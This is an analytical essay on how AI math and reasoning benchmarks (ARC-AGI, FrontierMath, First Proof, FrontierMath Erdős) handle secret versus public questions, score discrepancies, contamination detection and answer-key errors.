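The ARC Prize Foundation compares public questions, which every developer has, with semi-private ones. Before it accepts a score from an outside researcher's open-source system, ARC Prize requires the system's public and semi-private scores to be in "good agreement". The permitted difference depends on the version of the test:

| Test | Permitted difference | Which set ARC Prize's policy calls easier |
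|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 points | Public |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 points | About equal |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 points | Semi-private |

ARC-AGI-2 has a control that the public FrontierMath results lack. The foundation tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, whose accuracy should not have depended on whether a puzzle would later be public. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the designers then sorted the puzzles so that average human accuracy differed by only one point between the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets. A model with a much larger gap has probably benefited from the public puzzles in some way.

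However, the puzzles that are hard for people can differ from those that are hard for models. The designers also kept already-public puzzles in the public set and put new ones mainly in the secret sets. A model may therefore have been trained on some of the public puzzles years earlier, through ordinary web text, even if its developer did not target the test.

Three points is a very strict limit for sets of 120 puzzles, since it allows a difference of only three or four puzzles. A system that could solve half of all such puzzles would have a standard error of about 6.5 points on the gap, so it would exceed the limit by luck alone nearly two times in three. At 90% accuracy, it would still fail more than four times in ten. Matching the sets for difficulty reduces this noise somewhat, but the rule probably still excludes systems that have no real advantage on the public puzzles. It is better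 for excluding a system that has memorized those puzzles than for measuring a small advantage.

The foundation has published conflicting accounts of which ARC-AGI-3 set is harder. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* described the public games as "materially easier than the private set", by design. In its later testing policy, the foundation calls the public games harder and tells researchers to expect higher semi-private scores, without explaining the change. It may have revised its view after seeing how newer models did, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones in July, which fits the earlier account.

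The direction matters because the rule uses only the size of the difference. Suppose the later policy is right, and an unprepared system would score 50% on the public games and 60% on the semi-private ones. A system tuned to the public games might score 70% and 60%. Tuning would have raised its public score by 20 points, but it would still pass because the difference between its two scores is only 10 points. A fairer rule would compare each system's gap with the normal gap for unprepared systems.

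The 15-point range is wide partly because the sets are small, with 25 public games and 55 semi-private ones. If each game were scored only as a win or a loss, the standard error of the gap could be as high as 12 points. Partial credit for unfinished games usually makes the standard error smaller.

The foundation tracks the gap between closed models' public and semi-private scores over time, reasoning that a shrinking gap can be a sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. The gap also shrinks when models get close to a perfect score on both sets. ARC Prize lists ten models released between June and November 2026 at exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. A model with that semi-private score can score at most 1.5 points higher on the public set, even if it has memorized the public tasks.

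### OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini scores on FrontierMath

The same model can also get very different scores for reasons unrelated to access to the questions. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released o3 on FrontierMath and measured about 10%, compared with the 25.2% OpenAI had announced in December 2024. The difference looked suspicious because it came after the dispute over OpenAI's access.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had hinted at the cause at the announcement, when he said the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes him and concludes that 25% was probably an upper limit, from a version with more computing power than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI's announcement also included a second score of 10% or less, according to a comment by Glazer under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post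 from early 2025. Epoch AI's result was close to that lower score.

The questions also differed, since OpenAI used the early 180-problem version and Epoch AI used 290 problems. That difference cannot be the whole explanation. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the later set kept those problems, a model that got the same 45 right and failed every new problem would still have scored about 15%.

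Training on the answers would not explain the drop well either. A model that had memorized a 20-digit answer could produce it without hours of reasoning, and would give the same answer in Epoch AI's test. The drop is therefore weak evidence against memorization, at least in the version OpenAI released.

The difference for o3-mini, a smaller model, was about as large. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's score of 32%, with a Python tool, to Epoch AI's 11%. OpenAI also reported that the model solved more than 28% of the hardest group of problems, almost as high as its score on the whole set. Epoch AI found that o3-mini, at medium effort, did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two.

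A leak could produce similar scores on easy and hard problems, like OpenAI's, because a memorized answer is no harder to recall when the problem is difficult. A large amount of computing could do the same if it mainly helps with hard problems. Glazer had the model's written reasoning from the high-scoring run, which gave him a way to tell the two apart. The reasoning was extremely long, and in it the model questioned its own steps, corrected mistakes and backtracked until it settled on an approach, which looks like working out an answer rather than recalling one. Glazer was also fairly sure that the public could not get that level of performance from o3-mini.

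Epoch AI's own settings changed over the same period. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model working on a problem could read and write up to 10,000 tokens in the first FrontierMath paper, 100,000 in the tests of o3-mini and o4-mini in spring 2025, and one million by November 2025. The 2.0% that OpenAI showed beside o3's 25.2% came from models working under the smallest limit, so some of the apparent jump between generations came from a difference in compute.

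### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI's o3 showed a similar drop on the ARC puzzles. In late 2024, a preview version scored 76% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% with far more computing, at an estimated $20,000 per task. The o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at medium effort, according to *ARC-AGI-2*.

All three scores came from the same set of tasks, so the choice of questions cannot explain the drop. In the preview, spending about 100 times as much added 12 points. The fall from 76% to 53% is harder to interpret because the released version was a different model and also used less computing power.

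### Separating the four causes

A difference between two scores can come from the model version, the computing effort, the harness or the questions. In most of these cases, several changed at once:

| Scores compared | Model version | Computing effort | Harness | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath, 25.2% and about 10% | Different | Different | Probably different | Different |
| o3-mini on FrontierMath, 32% and 11% | Possibly different | Different | Different | Probably different |
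| o3 preview and released o3 on ARC-AGI-1, 76% and 53% | Different | Different | Unclear | Same |
| o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1, 76% and 88% | Same | Different | Probably the same | Same |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 98.6% | Same | Same setting | Different | Same |

The Astra comparison is the clearest because only the harness changed, but the two runs used different amounts of computing at the same effort setting. ARC Prize reports a cost of $26,098 for the lower score and $17,332 for the higher one, since the model did not have to work things out again with the better harness. Both runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in the foundation's testing policy. More effort also doesn't always raise the score. In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none" and 17.5% at low effort.

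Repeated attempts are another form of computing effort. GPT-5.4 solved 38% of Tier 4 problems at least once in ten runs, the same share that the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro solved in a single run. Comparing ten runs of one model with one run of the other would have hidden the difference between the models.

Tools can change both how many problems a model solves and which ones. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that ChatGPT Agent, the only system it compared that had web search, solved 14 problems that no other system solved. If more of those problems had been in the shared set than in the withheld set, web search alone could have produced a gap in scores that looked like misuse.

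Comparing shared and withheld scores from the same run avoids most of these problems, because the model, effort and harness are identical. Only the questions differ, which is why their difficulty matters so much. To investigate a dispute such as the one over o3, the custodian has to change one thing at a time. Epoch AI could start by rescoring its own run on only the 180 problems that OpenAI used. This would show how much of the difference came from the questions, and Epoch AI would not have to send anyone any problems.

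## Errors that secrecy hides, and tests that publish their questions

Comparing shared and withheld questions works only if the questions are sound. In June 2026, 19 months after its first paper on FrontierMath, Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the benchmark's 350 problems. Secrecy is probably one reason the errors lasted so long. Mathematicians who disagree with the answer to a published problem can post their own calculation for others to check. But hardly anyone outside Epoch AI, OpenAI and the contributors could read FrontierMath, and Epoch AI needed permission to show anyone else the original 300 problems, because OpenAI owns them.

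### The audit of FrontierMath

According to systems-analysis.ru, a second mathematician checked the answer, wording and grading program for each FrontierMath problem. A further review of 35 problems still found two wrong official answers, six problems with missing assumptions and two with answers that were too easy to guess.

Two wrong answers in 35 is about 6%, close to the error rate that Epoch AI estimated at the first release. If the missing assumptions count too, the rate is up to 23%, and with so small a sample the true figure could have been anywhere from about 12% to 39%. Epoch AI's later estimates did not reflect this possibility until it reviewed the whole set:

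| Date | Basis | Share of problems with errors |
|---|---|---|
| First release | Epoch AI's estimate | 7% |
| October 2025 | Errors known but not yet corrected | 2% |
| October 2025 | Cautious assumption | 10% |
| May 2026 | Fatal errors flagged in an AI-assisted review | About a third |
| June 2026 | Problems corrected or removed | 42% |

The first three figures come from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025).

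The models' answers revealed some errors. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems, one with a faulty grading program and one with a faulty statement. It also corrected a public sample problem. Several models had answered it with 281718171540, which was right for the problem as written but not as its author had meant it. When several models agree on a 12-digit number that differs from the official one, the official answer or the wording is probably wrong.

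In May, Epoch AI announced the results of the AI-assisted review. It thought most of the flags were valid but waited for a thorough human review before publishing new scores, since a model can also misread a problem or make a mistake. A month later it released the second version, with 123 problems corrected and five removed in Tiers 1 to 3, and 12 corrected and seven removed in Tier 4.

The final share is higher than the share flagged in May, so either the later work found more errors or Epoch AI also counted errors that were not fatal. Tier 4 lost 14% of its problems, while the lower tiers lost less than 2%. Research-level problems may be harder to repair because correcting them can require new research.

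An AI-assisted review can also miss errors that raise models' scores. A model is more likely to flag an official answer that differs from its own than a wrong one that matches. Even if people confirm every correction, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that models also make, so scores will be slightly too high.

### The effect on scores and rankings

In Tiers 1 to 3, 128 of the 300 problems had errors. If every error had made the official answer impossible to reach, a perfect mathematician would have scored 57%.

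In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled 127 runs by various models and found that 165 of the 290 private problems, also 57%, had been solved at least once. It estimated that even repeated runs of all these models would solve less than 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were likely too hard for these models. The two 57% figures match partly by coincidence, since a model can sometimes guess what a badly worded problem was meant to ask. But many of the problems that seemed too hard for AI were probably faulty.

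Scores on the corrected version are much higher. OpenAI had reported 51.7% for GPT-5.5 on the old Tiers 1 to 3, and the same model scored about 75% on the corrected Tier 4, which is harder. Different settings may explain part of that rise.

Corrections change a ranking only if the errors hurt some models more than others. Models from different developers mostly solve the same FrontierMath problems, so the corrections probably raised most of their scores together. The January fixes were an exception because the faulty grading program had rejected correct answers from five entries, all versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro or GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 Pro also solved the problem with the corrected statement. Each Tier 4 problem was worth about two percentage points, enough to change the order of two closely matched models.

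The wrong official answers could still help detect misuse. A model that had memorized OpenAI's copy of the solutions would repeat their mistakes, which it would not do if it had solved the problems itself. Epoch AI could search its old test records for these wrong answers. Matching a wrong 20-digit number would be strong evidence of a leak, unless the model could have made the same mistake as the problem's author.

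### Errors in public tests

Outsiders found many of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of about 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields. In 2025, outside researchers concluded that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, then had experts review a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers, and Scale AI added this result to its paper. Another team later verified 668 questions as they stood and published a version of the exam with many of the others repaired.

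The two error rates differ, but anyone can look up a disputed question and decide who is right. With FrontierMath, readers know how many problems Epoch AI corrected but cannot see whether a typical error was a missing word or a false theorem.

Publishing a test's questions does not prevent errors. OpenAI found that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a public coding test, were broken, and a faulty FrontierMath sample problem was public for almost 11 months before Epoch AI corrected it. Error rates from different reviews are not directly comparable, because the reviewers looked for different kinds of faults, but they suggest that very difficult tests often contain many errors, whether or not the questions are secret.

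### Samples, logs and trusted reviewers

Epoch AI publishes 12 FrontierMath problems and lets readers inspect the models' attempts at them. These logs are a good way to check the harness, so a custodian can argue that outsiders don't need every question. But the logs are much less useful for finding errors in the other 326 problems.

Even if Epoch AI had picked the 12 samples at random and all of them had been faultless, an error rate of 22% in the whole set would still have been plausible. A custodian that picks samples as illustrations will probably choose clear, well-tested ones.

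Trusted reviewers are a better substitute, and the 2026 audit shows that a custodian can find many errors without publishing anything. The original reviewers missed many of them, perhaps because it is easy to follow a plausible solution and overlook its mistake. A reviewer who solved each problem before seeing the official answer would catch more, but that can take a specialist days. AI models can do some of this work cheaply, but running them on a developer's servers may expose the custodian's solutions as well as its questions.

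Readers would still have to trust the custodian's account of the errors. Epoch AI could make its account easier to trust by publishing the 12 problems it removed and explaining what was wrong with each. Those problems no longer affect any score, but OpenAI would have to agree to the publication of the ones it owns.

### Three tests with little to hide

Other mathematics tests avoid this difficulty by needing secrecy only briefly, or hardly at all:

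| Test | What is secret | Who or what grades the answers | When a problem leaves the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof | Problems and solutions, until the end of grading | Expert mathematicians | After one use |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | The verifiers, except from buyers | A program written for each problem | When someone solves it |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Nothing | The proof checker Lean | For later models, when a solution could be in their training data |

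### First Proof

First Proof is a nonprofit project run by university mathematicians. Its contributors supply problems from their own research that they have solved but not yet published. First Proof uses each problem only once, whereas the ARC Prize Foundation replaces its puzzles about once a year.

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a first batch of ten questions, which the organisers published in February 2026 together with encrypted solutions. They released the readable solutions about a week later. Encryption kept the solutions secret until then, and anyone who had saved the encrypted files could check that the organisers had not changed the solutions after seeing the models' answers.

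The organisers had already tried many of the questions on Google's and OpenAI's models. They opted out of having their data used for training, but Google kept it for three days and OpenAI for 30. The companies therefore received those questions early, though not the solutions.

Participants in the first batch could work however they liked, so the results were hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems its staff had picked the best of a few attempts, and that its process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. For the second batch, the organisers ran the test themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, set out the procedure:

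1. Contributors write a problem and a full solution. They may discuss the problem with an AI model only under zero data retention, and they agree not to work for AI companies during the project.
2. They try the problem on several leading models, also under zero data retention, to check that it is clear and that no standard method or existing paper solves it. In the second batch, the organisers dropped two problems because the literature already contained most of the answer.
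3. The organisers run each AI system on a rented machine they control. The system receives all ten problems at once and has 24 hours to return its proofs, with no human help.
4. Expert referees grade the proofs without knowing which system wrote them. At least two referees read each proof.
5. The organisers publish the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs.

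The models still run on their developers' servers, so the developers receive the problems in the third step. This does little harm, because the organisers published both the June and October batches within two weeks of testing. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which kept the ARC Prize Foundation from testing Fable 5 at its release, would hardly matter here. A developer could still recognise the organisers' requests and send them to a stronger model than the one it sells, and this might not be visible in the logs.

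The third batch added separate scores for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a proof needed at least 0.5 to count as correct. A missing proof scored 0. If a wrong proof scores −1 and a correct one scores 1, a system should submit a proof only when it is more than 50% sure the proof is correct.

First Proof (2026) published the results on 14 October, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the scores of all five systems:

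| System | Main models | Correct proofs out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, from an academic team | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| MerLean, from an academic team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | – |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | – |
| Humanize, an open-weight system | Kimi K3 | 0 | About $2,000 |

Siege submitted only five proofs, three of which were correct. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

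Ten problems are too few for a precise ranking. If ProofCouncil solved the same seven problems as Astra and two more, the systems differed on only those two. When two equally good systems differ on two problems, half the time one of them will have solved both. But the gap between Astra and Humanize is far too large to be luck.

The results are also hard to compare over time. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June, which First Proof counts as an improvement. But the October problems had solutions of up to 12 pages, compared with eight in June, and the scoring had changed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the two batches for this reason. First Proof could run one older model on every new batch to measure its difficulty. OpenAI's model cost only $117 to run in June, so the main demand would be on the referees' time.

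Referees' time limits this design. First Proof used 30 referees for 39 proofs in June, and Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". New problems are also scarce, since a typical mathematician may produce only a few suitable ones a year.

An unpublished problem may also be close to published work. One of the June problems, contributed by Richard Schwartz, was a variation on a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that he had already proved. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof, and several copied its terminology without citing it. Schwartz had expected a model might recognise and adapt the paper. Doing so takes real mathematical skill, but much less than finding the original idea, which took him about four years.

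First Proof takes donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models it tests. The money helps pay for writing and grading problems, but none of it goes to the editors who make the final decisions. First Proof also publishes the proofs and the referees' reports, which is a better safeguard than that rule because any mathematician who suspects favouritism can read them.

A published batch is no longer a clean test of solving ability, but it can serve other purposes. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused some of the June proofs to test whether AI could find the errors in them. The researchers had to block GitHub and First Proof's website and check which pages the models had visited, because the referees' verdicts were online.

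### FrontierMath: Open Problems

The questions in FrontierMath: Open Problems are public and unsolved, so there is no answer key to leak. The benchmark started with 14 problems in January 2026 and grew to 50 in July.

A computer can grade these problems because Epoch AI picks ones where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows, which is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Nobody knew of one when Epoch AI added the problem. A verifier can quickly check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are far too many possible grids to try them all.

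Other problems require a general method. The verifier runs the proposed method on unsolved cases that are too large for brute force. Success is strong evidence that the method works, but does not prove that it always will.

Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers to help pay for the problems. In its January announcement, *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI said it would sell to anyone on uniform terms and give nobody exclusive access. Buyers must tell Epoch AI and the problem's contributor if the verifier accepts a solution, and all three then share the right to publish it. Anyone else can email a proposed solution, and Epoch AI will try to run the verifier on it. OpenAI was still the only buyer in September 2026, according to Epoch AI. Unlike the original FrontierMath problems, these belong to Epoch AI alone.

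A buyer can use the verifier to check thousands of attempts automatically, or to train a model by rewarding answers the verifier accepts. This is hardly an advantage for the Hadamard problem, since any programmer can write the check, but it helps more when the verifier is complicated. Even then, the buyer mostly gains a faster way to find real solutions, which are useful to mathematicians however the model found them. The danger is that a model with unlimited attempts will find a wrong answer that a faulty verifier accepts.

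Epoch AI tests its verifiers on similar problems with known solutions, and a mathematician must confirm a solution before it counts. Even so, in July Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find a way to tell whether a knot can be untied by passing the string through itself once, which Epoch AI had used in January as its example of a "breakthrough" problem. In September, Epoch AI removed another problem because the required object might be too large to check.

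Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that at least 10% and probably less than 40% of the problems in the set have no solution, so a model's failure on a single problem means little. One problem amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a question about the shape of higher-dimensional space. Epoch AI included it because experts disagreed on the answer.

The benchmark has no percentage score. Epoch AI runs leading models four times on each problem and retires a problem once anyone solves it, because later models could look up the solution. The record therefore shows when AI first solved problems of a given importance, but readers cannot use it to rank two models released a year apart.

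It can also be hard to decide who solved a problem. In August, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a team of three people and Claude had found. A day earlier, it had credited humans with a problem about the Mathieu group M23, although one of its solvers had said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases and applied it to several problems, which changed the number credited to AI.

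A model may also rely on a solution already published in an obscure paper. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, did not know about. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Secrecy could not have prevented this, because the problems and their solutions were already public.

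### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom later helped to build a more controlled test, FrontierMath Erdős, from the same source. His website lists 1,217 Erdős problems of widely varying importance, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 that seemed important and difficult, and Epoch AI published the problems and the testing software.

In FrontierMath Erdős, a model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, which checks every step of the proof automatically. A person still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem, because omitting a condition can make a hard problem trivial. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 50 of the 68 statements came from an existing Google collection. AI wrote the other 18 under Epoch AI's direction, and Epoch AI was looking for more experts to review them. Because the statements are public, any Lean user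 can look for mistakes in them, which was impossible with the original FrontierMath.

Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could consult an offline collection of mathematics papers. On 1 September, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 had solved none.

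In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more problems. These solutions cost $363 to $1,384 each, so none would have fitted within a $300 budget. Including failed attempts, Epoch AI spent over $220,000 to get five solutions, compared with about $20,000 for the official test.

Lean also makes the task harder. An OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture with an 18-page written proof, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A model could therefore find the key idea for one of the 68 problems and still score nothing because it ran out of money while writing the proof in Lean.

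Epoch AI also reports the failures, which is the main advantage over company announcements. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that announcements of successes omit how many problems AI attempted and what the attempts cost. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) had already given such figures for a less selective list, on which an AI agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each.

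OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried when it released a large set of results in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, and that 63% of these results were full solutions. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten, so outsiders can't repeat most of the work, whereas they can repeat Epoch AI's test.

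Releases like this also make a public list of open problems less useful as a test, because future models may learn the solutions in training. Epoch AI plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. That removes the contamination, but it also removes the problems earlier models solved. If the five Astra has solved are excluded, Astra scores zero on the other 63, and no later model can do worse. A decline would be visible only if a newer model failed one of those five problems despite its published solution.
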